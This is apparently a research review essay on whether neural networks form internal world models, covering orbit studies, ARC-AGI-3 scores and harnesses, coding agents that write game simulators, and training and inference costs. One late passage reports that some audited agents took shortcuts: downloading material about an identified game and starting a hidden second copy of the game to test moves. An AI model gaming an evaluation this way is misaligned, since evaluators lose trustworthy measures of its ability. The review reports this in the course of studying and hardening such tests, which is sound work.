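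Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure with orbits to the form of the input. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network represents two neighboring bins as no more related than any two words. Even after training, a linear probe explained only 86 per cent of the variation in the bins' positions, and a network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

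Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, with some noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate long-range predictions. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time step is short. Limiting the network to two positions pushed it towards representing the force.

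So the original failure doesn't show that transformers can't learn such a law. But Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they already knew which law they wanted the network to learn. Their simulations also had a single planet orbiting a sun of fixed strength, so the network never had to learn the role of mass. In that setting the force depends only on the planet's present position, which is part of the input, so Garg's concern about easy clues applies. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not change the network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit would change.

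### What a capable agent must contain

These networks only had to predict. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can reach many different goals, and proved that such an agent's behavior must contain a model of its environment. Their method, a counterpart to inverse planning, infers this model from the agent's actions and goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules for how the state changes, which may involve chance. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem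 makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it learned its skills.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose that nudging a block knocks it over with an unknown probability P. The agent must nudge the block n times, setting it up again each time, and can choose either of two goals: the block falls at most r times, or it falls more than r times. An ideal agent picks the more likely goal. When r is small, that is "more than r". As r increases, the agent switches to "at most r" around the median number of falls, which is close to P × n. If n is 100 and the agent switches when r is 30, P must be about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole rule of change.

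A less than ideal agent may switch too early or too late, but the error has a limit:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.3, n = 101 and the agent is at least half as successful as the best possible one, the estimate is off by at most 0.09. If n = 10,001, it is off by at most 0.009. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate models. This contradicts Rodney Brooks's view that an intelligent agent can use the world as its own model, at least for agents this capable. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a model if it optimizes only the immediate result of its next action.

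The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the block falls once in a thousand nudges, the same agent with n = 101 may be off by 0.006, six times the true probability, so it could behave as if the block never fell. The theorem also shows only that someone could recover a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with one.

Real agents are usually competent only in some areas. If an agent completely fails some of the goals used in the proof, δ equals 1 and the formula sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They still recovered the rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an average can hide large errors in the areas where an agent fails, and the environment was very small. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability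 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, randomness and less general agents.

The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem. They did one task extremely well, but the network trained on shortest routes couldn't reach its destination after being pushed off course, so it was not a general agent in the theorem's sense.

### Larger models

Some evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, which was the strongest neural chess engine when Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that its network represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of the current move depends on those representations. This shows that a network can learn to look ahead, though only in a game it was trained to play well.

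General language models are harder to study because companies rarely release the internal numbers of their best ones, so researchers often have to judge them by their answers. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues fully determined the seating, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, so it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on compression.

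The 2025 paper includes a small test of three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, labeled only as an "outcome". The models had to fill in the rest, and most of their answers were poor. Within one solar system, the outcome is a constant divided by the squared distance, so a person who recognized the force as gravity could find the constant from a single example.

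Any of these models could have stated the law of gravitation if asked, so they probably had difficulty recognizing where it applied or carrying out hundreds of calculations. The test didn't examine whether they would do better if they used code for the calculations. It also covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it can't settle what the largest current networks have learned.

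### What should count as having a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", which is one reason researchers can disagree about the same network. A reasonable standard would have three parts. First, researchers should be able to decode the state of the world from the network's internal state better than they could from simple clues in the input. Second, changing that internal state should change the network's behavior in the right way. Third, the network should give compatible answers when different questions or histories concern the same state of the world.

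Consistency is the hardest of these to meet. A probe could locate the taxi 91 per cent of the time in a network that failed nine out of ten compression tests. Consistency also has to be judged over a stated range of questions, because no model covers everything. For example, the network that fitted ellipses had a good model of orbits and a poorer one of forces. Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting the full standard, for questions about legal moves.

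An explicit model meets this standard almost automatically, because a planner works directly from its readable variables and a single set of rules. The rules may be wrong, but they will be wrong in the same way each time, which makes the error easier to find. Training on prediction alone has produced real internal models in some narrow worlds, especially when the training data were varied, but not dependably enough to make explicit models unnecessary. Whether much larger networks would form such models dependably is an open question, and answering it will require consistency tests as well as probes.

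## Handling unfamiliar situations, and how to test it

Researchers can also compare the approaches by putting a system in a situation it has never encountered and measuring how quickly it learns to act well. Advocates of explicit models expect networks to struggle, because their training can't have covered the situation. The most direct test so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. Within eight months the best score rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, and both sides can cite how that happened as support for their view.

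### Games without instructions

At every step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. According to ARC Prize (2026), the agent has to explore, learn how the game works and what counts as winning, and use that knowledge in harder levels to succeed.

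In ls20, one of the public games, the player steers a small block through a maze in a limited number of moves. A corner of the screen shows the symbol the player carries, and the exit is a door with its own symbol. Moving over certain tiles changes the player's symbol, and the door opens only when the two symbols match. A newcomer typically bumps into the door a few times before suspecting that the symbols matter.

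The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. Under the rules at launch, the score for a completed level was

min(1, baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 40 actions and the agent takes 80, it scores 0.25 for the level. If it takes 400, it scores 0.01. An agent can therefore finish many levels and still score very low overall. People score 100 per cent more or less by definition, because the baseline comes from their own play.

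Only actions in the game count toward an agent's score, so it may think for an hour or try a thousand moves in its own simulator without penalty. This favors systems that plan with a model, whether the model is explicit or latent.

Twenty-five of the games are public, and ARC Prize describes them as an easier demonstration set. It bases its official scores on other games, which it keeps hidden so that nobody can memorize them.

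### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch, ARC Prize put frontier AI at 0.26 per cent. The foundation then examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In some runs, a model identified what an action did but never fitted it into a general rule. In others, it misidentified the game as a familiar one, or got through an early level without learning anything that helped on the next. These are failures to build a good model of the game, as Tenenbaum would have predicted.

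Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and according to OpenAI, changing two settings tripled that score. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves the model's reasoning.

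The table combines these figures with the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* and the standard-harness scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's 4 December announcement.

| Model | Month of release | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
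| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also held a contest for open-source systems that run offline, so entrants couldn't use the big commercial models. The team Tufa Labs won with 72.6 per cent, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness, although the two may not have played the same hidden games. Nobody has claimed the $700,000 that the foundation set aside for the first eligible entry to score 100 per cent.

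### One model, two harnesses

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects as it plays. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Neither harness contains information about the games.

Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper. Astra's 62.7 per cent cost about $26,100 and its 99.9 per cent about $18,800. The effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, shows why:

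| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Lowering the reasoning effort made the standard runs more expensive, because Astra then needed more actions and each action requires another call to the model. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent there with reasoning switched off. In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were more than three times as fast. Most of the gap between the two scores therefore seems to come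 from memory, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again from its own notes.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave prominence only to the higher figure, 99.9 per cent. Many news reports, including TNW's, then compared it with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored using the standard harness. With that same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" and will publish both kinds of score from now on.

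The right number to use depends on the purpose. A comparison between companies' models should use the same harness for all of them. A test of what a system can do in normal use can reasonably let it remember what it has just worked out, since human players do too. The adapter result matters more to the dispute over explicit models, because it shows that Astra could learn nearly all of the games without being required to write a simulator.

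### Agents that write the game as code

In the spring, when frontier models still scored below 1 per cent, some researchers did require an explicit world model. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex empty Python templates for the game's rules, for reading and drawing the screen, and for a planner. The agent filled them in as it played. A verifier replayed every recorded action in the agent's program and checked that it produced the same screens as the game. Another tool carried out plans one action at a time and stopped at the first wrong prediction. Between turns, a controlling script prompted the agent to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules.

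This agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1 per cent with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.3 per cent with GPT-5.4.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends WorldCoder, the system that learned Sokoban by writing Python. WorldCoder and PoE-World had to be given the objects in a scene, but OPINE-World writes its own code to pick them out of the grid and revises that code when its predictions fail. It also keeps notes in English, where it can record a tentative idea such as "this color may matter" before it has enough information to turn the idea into code.

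It also counts what each action does to each type of object. If an action has had effect e in C of n trials, and m different effects are possible, the system estimates the probability of e as

(1 + C) / (m + n)

Suppose the system has clicked on blue tiles ten times. Six turned red and four did nothing, so the estimated probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12. The uncertainty is 0.98 on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). In a game without chance, the same action in the same situation must have the same effect, so a mixed record means that the description of the situation leaves something out. If the six tiles that changed all touched a wall and the other four didn't, splitting the record into these two groups reduces the uncertainty to 0.54 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The system keeps the distinction and suggests further clicks where it has few observations.

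OPINE-World raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. Without the counts, it scored 20 points less. This drop is more informative than the overall gain, because OPINE-World changed nearly everything about how the model played. The drop is evidence for one of the older claims about explicit models, that a system which represents its own uncertainty can choose better experiments. EMPA used the same idea when it searched for untried collisions.

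Zeng and colleagues' agent, Schema, also writes each game as a program, tests the program and plans inside it. It scored 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, though their procedure allowed second attempts. All three agents rely on a large language model to write the code. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* only sketches how AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network, might play these games.

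### Taking the parts away

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, simplification and verification, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compares four versions of a simpler agent:

1. The text version has to keep a short written description of how the game works.
2. The executable version must also maintain a program that simulates the game and a planner that uses it.
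3. The simplification version adds prompts, between turns, to make the program shorter and more general.
4. The verification version adds fixed templates and the tools that test the program. The program has to reproduce every cell of every recorded screen, apart from animations and the screens that end an attempt.

All four versions use Codex with the same access to files and Python. The text version can write short pieces of code at any time but isn't told to keep a simulator. Rodionov ran each version with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. Every combination played each of the 25 public games once, for a total of 400 games. The scores are percentages.

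| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Removing verification lowered scores by 0.6 to 8.6 points, or 4.5 on average. Removing the simplification prompts as well lowered the average by another 4.0 points, although the weakest setting gained 2.9. Then dropping the requirement for an executable model raised the average by 1.8 points. Only GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort scored higher with the executable model than with text alone, by 4 points, while GPT-5.5 at high effort scored almost 8 points lower.

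An unchecked program was therefore no better than a description in English, and possibly worse. Rodionov plausibly explains that maintaining a simulator takes time and attention, and that planning with a wrong one misleads the agent. The program helped once the agent had tools for comparing it with what had happened in the game. This agrees with the earlier work on Atari and board games, where checking code against observations accounted for much of the benefit. But the verification version also received templates and helper programs, so the last step changed several things at once. Rodionov also didn't test verification without simplification.

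Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made far more difference than any of the three mechanisms. At the same effort, it added 18 to 32 points, depending on the version.

Some of the smaller differences are probably luck. In the May experiments, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.5 on one game by 100 per cent to 58 and on another by 50 to 9, even though GPT-5.5 was clearly the better player overall. If the gap between two versions on a single game varied by 40 points from run to run, the gap between their averages over 25 games would still vary by about 8. But the verification version came first in all four settings. If the versions were equally good, some version would come first in all four only about once in 64 experiments.

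The program looks even less necessary in the follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the two highest effort settings, the verification version completed every public level and scored about 99 per cent, using fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At maximum effort, the text version also completed every level, with 41 per cent fewer actions than the baseline. The verification version still scored higher and succeeded at lower effort, but it used considerably more computation.

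According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3 per cent on the same public games in its ordinary evaluation. A compulsory simulator can't explain most of the gap between that score and a completed set of games, because the text version didn't have one. It did have files, Python and a continuing conversation.

The study doesn't show that explicit models are useless, because every agent in it had one in some form. The text version wrote down the rules of every game in English, which a person could read and edit, but it didn't have to keep them in a form that a computer can run. Separating the value of the written description from that of the network's own latent understanding would require a fifth version with neither notes nor code.

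### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra was not required to write rules in either form, but ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It expressed the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. A hypothetical example for ls20 is "door opens iff mine = door; tile A: turn mine 90°". EMPA needed a ready-made language to write rules this briefly.

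Tenenbaum's side can see this as a vindication, because the model that finally mastered the games wrote explicit rules as it played, whereas the models that failed in the spring hadn't combined their observations into rules. Sutton's side can answer that general training produced even the habit of writing rules. On this view, a better network made the agents of May and July unnecessary within a few months. If training produces explicit models whenever they are useful, there is little reason to build special machinery for them, except perhaps where people need to inspect the result.

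Both readings assume that the shorthand helped. ARC Prize reported it as an observation, not an experimental result, and Astra's 96.7 per cent with reasoning switched off suggests that it didn't need much written reasoning, although it may still have made short notes in its visible replies. In a test similar to the interventions on Othello-GPT, researchers could change one rule in Astra's notes, for example by swapping the effects of two tiles, and see whether its next moves follow the altered rule. If they don't, the notes describe the game but Astra doesn't use them to choose its moves.

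### What a fair comparison needs

In the month Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, a reader could have concluded from these games either that the harness matters more than the model or that the model matters most. Gemini 4 Argon's two scores are 48 points apart. Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to completing every level, TNW reports. A test of explicit models has to keep the network fixed and change only whether it is required to write an explicit model, as Rodionov did. Comparing a bare model with an elaborate agent mixes the effect of the program with the effects of memory, tools and extra attempts.

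Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the contest's prize for the best paper, gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. Their work illustrates how much memory alone can offer. The history contains observations rather than rules, so it is not an executable world model, and a fair comparison would include both approaches.

The versions being compared also have to use the same amount of computation and get the same number of attempts. The official score counts actions but not computation, so a version that uses several times as many tokens to test its program is not penalized. Second attempts can also inflate a score. Schema replayed any game on which it had scored below 80, using a stronger model or more effort, and kept the better result. If a system scores 100 on half of its attempts at a game and 0 on the rest, its true average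 is 50, but a second try after each failure would raise its reported average to 75.

Nearly all the evidence on agents that write programs comes from the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on these and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones, so results on the public set can overstate an agent's ability even when nobody has cheated. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also came out after the public games, and may have been trained on them.

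Agents sometimes take shortcuts that can distort a test of how they handle unfamiliar situations. While auditing early runs, Rodionov found that one agent had apparently identified the game it was playing and downloaded material about it from the web. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves that wouldn't count. He then removed the games' names from everything the agent could see, cut off its general internet access and blocked second copies. The simpler versions of the agent had been more likely to take such shortcuts, so without these measures the study could have underestimated the benefit of a world model.

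Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorizing them, but the model may still have practiced on similar ones. A company can generate any number of small puzzle games and use them for reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the player has won. Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn new games of this kind, but it doesn't establish that Astra can cope equally well with new kinds of situations.

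The games also suit models written as code because they take place on a small grid, one turn at a time, and the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. A verifier can require a program to reproduce all 4,096 cells of a screen. In a video of a kitchen, no two frames match exactly, so the same test would reject a good model because of a flickering lamp. The verification version's advantage might shrink or disappear in such a setting, or it might grow if networks handle this variation even worse than programs do. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, and it has no people in it whose beliefs and goals an agent would need to work out.

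### Beyond puzzle games

GPT-6 Astra made much less progress on other kinds of work. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra improved at long pieces of knowledge work and made up fewer facts. But it did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

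Explicit models may be harder to use in open-ended work, where it isn't obvious what an agent would write down. In a game, an agent can check its prediction after every move, but a research report offers no such check, which leaves little feedback for reinforcement learning or a verifier to use. Keeping several hypotheses and looking for evidence that would distinguish between them, as OPINE-World does, could in principle help a model that sticks to its first idea, but nobody has shown this outside games.

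The simplest improvement would be to repeat Rodionov's comparison on hidden games, with several runs per game and the same number of tokens for every version. It should include the missing version without notes or code, and the searchable history. Advocates of explicit models should expect the gap to widen as games get longer and rules have more distant consequences, while advocates of scaling should expect each new generation of models to narrow it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the public set.

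A second kind of test would change a rule after an agent has mastered a game. A program should need only a small edit, while a network that relies on a latent model may need many more examples or may keep reverting to its old behavior. Courtis and colleagues have tried part of this by altering a mechanic, introducing new objects and changing a global rule, but they were comparing ways of organizing a program, not programs with networks.

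The positions differ most over worlds that are hard to write down. A useful test would therefore start with games that today's agents can already solve and add chance, hidden information and other characters who act on mistaken beliefs, one at a time. ARC Prize plans a different test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will require new ideas as well as the application of known ones.

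## What each path costs in computation and human labour

All the agents that Rodionov compared on ARC-AGI-3, with or without a program of the game, ran on a language model that was very expensive to train. Counting only the computation they used during play leaves out most of the cost. A fuller comparison includes training the model, running it, data and experts' time.

| Cost | Large language model | Explicit model |
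|---|---|---|
| Training | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one final run | Little or none, unless a language model has to write it |
| Answering | A predictable amount of computation per token, but often many tokens | Anything from milliseconds to longer than anyone can wait |
| Data | Trillions of words | A few observations, plus whatever its authors already know |
| Expert time | Large research teams, whose work serves every later use | Traditionally days or weeks for each new model |

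### Training a large network

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 246 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $490 million. The run also used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These figures are uncertain because they rest largely on xAI's vague public statements.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. The gap roughly matches the improvement in chips, which deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. If costs had kept growing at that 3.5-fold rate, a leading run a year after Grok 4's would have cost around $1.7 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive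 run shown is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. But estimates exist for only some models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive ones.

The final training run is a small part of what an AI company spends on computation for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computation in 2024, and that only a tenth of that went on training the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs took 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

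People are a large expense too. In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. Scaling therefore still takes a great deal of expert time as well as computation, and spreads the cost of both over everything the model can do.

### What a child hears and a brain consumes

The leading companies rarely disclose how much text they train on. Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen3, a 2025 model with public weights, on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12. Qwen3's training text was more than 300,000 times as large as that upper estimate.

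The gap in energy is almost as wide. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours between birth and the age of 18. Training Grok 4 took 100,000 times that much energy.

One objection is that evolution did much of the child's learning in advance. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador partly answered this in 2019 by pointing out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution can have passed on only a compact design and some rules for learning. This fits Tenenbaum's view that a learner needs the right starting structure more than it needs data. However, evolution found that structure through an immense amount of trial and error, and engineers would have to find theirs by insight or their own search.

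Word counts also leave out what children take in through their senses. LeCun's estimate of how much a four-year-old has seen would close the data gap between children and language models, at least when measured in bytes.

The child and the network use their energy to learn different things. On the same 20 watts, the child also learns to walk, recognize faces and get along with a family. The network learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no child does, and its developers can copy it. If a million people share Grok 4, its training used 310 kilowatt-hours per person, less than a brain uses in two years. The comparison with children is good evidence that machines could learn from far less data, but it doesn't favor any particular design.

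### The price of an answer

Once a network is trained, answers of a given quality quickly become cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In an example from *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

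Lower prices haven't necessarily saved users money. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from more than 3,000 models. On this index, prices fell by about half in a year, much more slowly than on Roodman's measure, which follows only the cheapest option. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. Difficult work can still be expensive. ARC Prize reports a cost of $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness.

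Cheaper language models weaken the argument that AI needs explicit models to be affordable, but they also make it cheaper to have a language model write explicit models.

### Why explicit models can be slow

A neural network needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, however hard the question is. In an explicit model, the computation needed for inference varies with the problem. The most direct exact method lists every combination of values the unknown variables could take, so each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the list.

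| Yes-or-no variables | Combinations | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 18 minutes |

With 60 variables, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years.

The amount of computation depends as much on how the variables are linked as on how many there are. Suppose a model covers 30 days of weather, each wet or dry, and each day depends only on the day before. A program can work through the month one day at a time, carrying forward two probabilities, and finish after about 120 multiplications. The computation grows exponentially again when many variables affect one another and the program can't deal with them separately. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard in general, so any method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems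 that computer scientists believe have none.

Sampling doesn't remove the difficulty. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard in the worst case. For example, suppose a lock has 30 switches and only one setting opens it. If a program sets the switches at random and then observes that the lock is open, rejection sampling will throw away about a billion runs for each one it keeps. Weighting the runs doesn't help either, because a failed run doesn't show which switch to change.

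These proofs apply to the problem itself, so they limit neural networks as well as probabilistic programs. A neural network can always answer quickly because its answer isn't guaranteed to be close to the right one.

### Making inference affordable

Tenenbaum's main reply is to write a small, temporary model for each question, as the model synthesis architecture does. If a program has to check every combination of 30 binary variables, leaving out ten makes the work about a thousand times smaller, at the risk of leaving out one that matters. Small models can still be slow. The program that Ying and colleagues wrote to judge sentences about a player's beliefs needed up to 20 seconds per move with only two or three boxes.

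A neural network can also learn which possibilities a sampler should try. In 2019 the Etalumis project ran a simulator of particle collisions as a probabilistic program, and worked backwards from detector readings to the particles that could have caused them. A standard sampler took 115 hours on one collision. A sampler guided by a trained network took half an hour, partly because its runs were independent and could be spread over many machines. But training the network required a supercomputer, so this approach saves computation overall only if there are many similar questions to answer.

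Graphics processors help when many runs perform the same operations. NumPyro's developers reported in 2019 that their probabilistic programming library ran each sampling step about 20 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor, in a model of more than half a million records. The gain is smaller for programs whose runs branch in different directions, because graphics processors work best when they apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

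Faster hardware can't keep up with exponential growth for long. If a program must check every combination, a 20-fold speed-up lets it handle about four more yes-or-no variables in the same time, and a 230-fold speed-up about eight. Deciding what to leave out matters more, and human experts used to do this.

### Forty years of Cyc

The best-known attempt to write down common sense by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff entered facts and rules in formal logic, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat expected to need hand-coding only at the start, because the system would learn by reading once it knew enough. He estimated in 1986 that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

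According to a history by Yuxi Liu, Lenat's Cyc project had collected about 30 million assertions by the time he died in 2023, which had cost $200 million and taken 2,000 person-years of work. The project sold some specialized applications, but its system never became able to teach itself from ordinary text. General-purpose logical reasoning over so many assertions was too slow, so the engineers added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

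Cyc's total budget was less than half the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so money alone doesn't explain the difference in results. People had to keep adding knowledge to Cyc by hand, and a new assertion about restaurants didn't help it with hospitals. A language model learns about both from the same text by the same procedure.

Cyc is therefore strong evidence against writing one enormous model by hand. It is weaker evidence against Tenenbaum's plan, because he wants small, temporary models that handle uncertainty, and he wants a machine to write most of the code.

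### From weeks to a day?

In his 2026 essay, Tenenbaum predicts that over the next two years, coding agents will increasingly let researchers program in a day or less the kind of Bayesian model that used to take weeks.

Indirect but encouraging evidence suggests that writing models can take less human labour. Writing a model involves choosing its variables and working out how they change. The agent Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, does both for unfamiliar puzzle games. It first turns the grid into objects and relations, then writes the rules as a program. Earlier, WorldCoder wrote a usable model of Sokoban for about $15. Better programming languages should also help. ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) claims that programs written with MIT's probabilistic programming tools need about a twentieth as many lines as expert handwritten code and run at least as fast.

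None of these results compares how long experienced scientists take to build the same Bayesian model with and without a coding agent. A proper test of the prediction would measure that and also check whether the models are any good. An agent playing a game finds out within one move that its program is wrong, but testing a model of why people misjudge risks may require an experiment with hundreds of participants. Yi and colleagues' system was noticeably less accurate when GPT-4o invented the rules for household actions and conversations than when they wrote the rules themselves. Tenenbaum is probably right about the programming, but finding out whether a model is true will often still take weeks.

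### A puzzle solver with no neural network

The program AlexNot shows that explicit reasoning can take little computation once someone has done the design work. Case and Danger built it, with help from Claude models on the code and research, to solve the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles don't involve taking actions, unlike the games of ARC-AGI-3.

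AlexNot uses an evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce the examples with few errors. The search repeatedly varies promising programs and keeps the better ones, guided by pattern-matchers based on ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting. The search produces a set of readable programs with approximate probabilities.

It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33 per cent). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost about $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. According to ARC Prize, the 2025 contest winner, a neural system called NVARC, cost $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much.

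Case and Danger put AlexNot's score on a par with the top three of 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists those scores as 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 per cent, so AlexNot would have come third. But AlexNot was scored on public puzzles, and the contest used private ones. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that people can study the public set, while the private set is hidden from outsiders. Designers can therefore adapt a system to the public puzzles, even unintentionally.

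The combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, where NVARC alone had scored 27.64 per cent the year before. The symbolic program evidently solved some puzzles that the network could not, with almost no extra computation.

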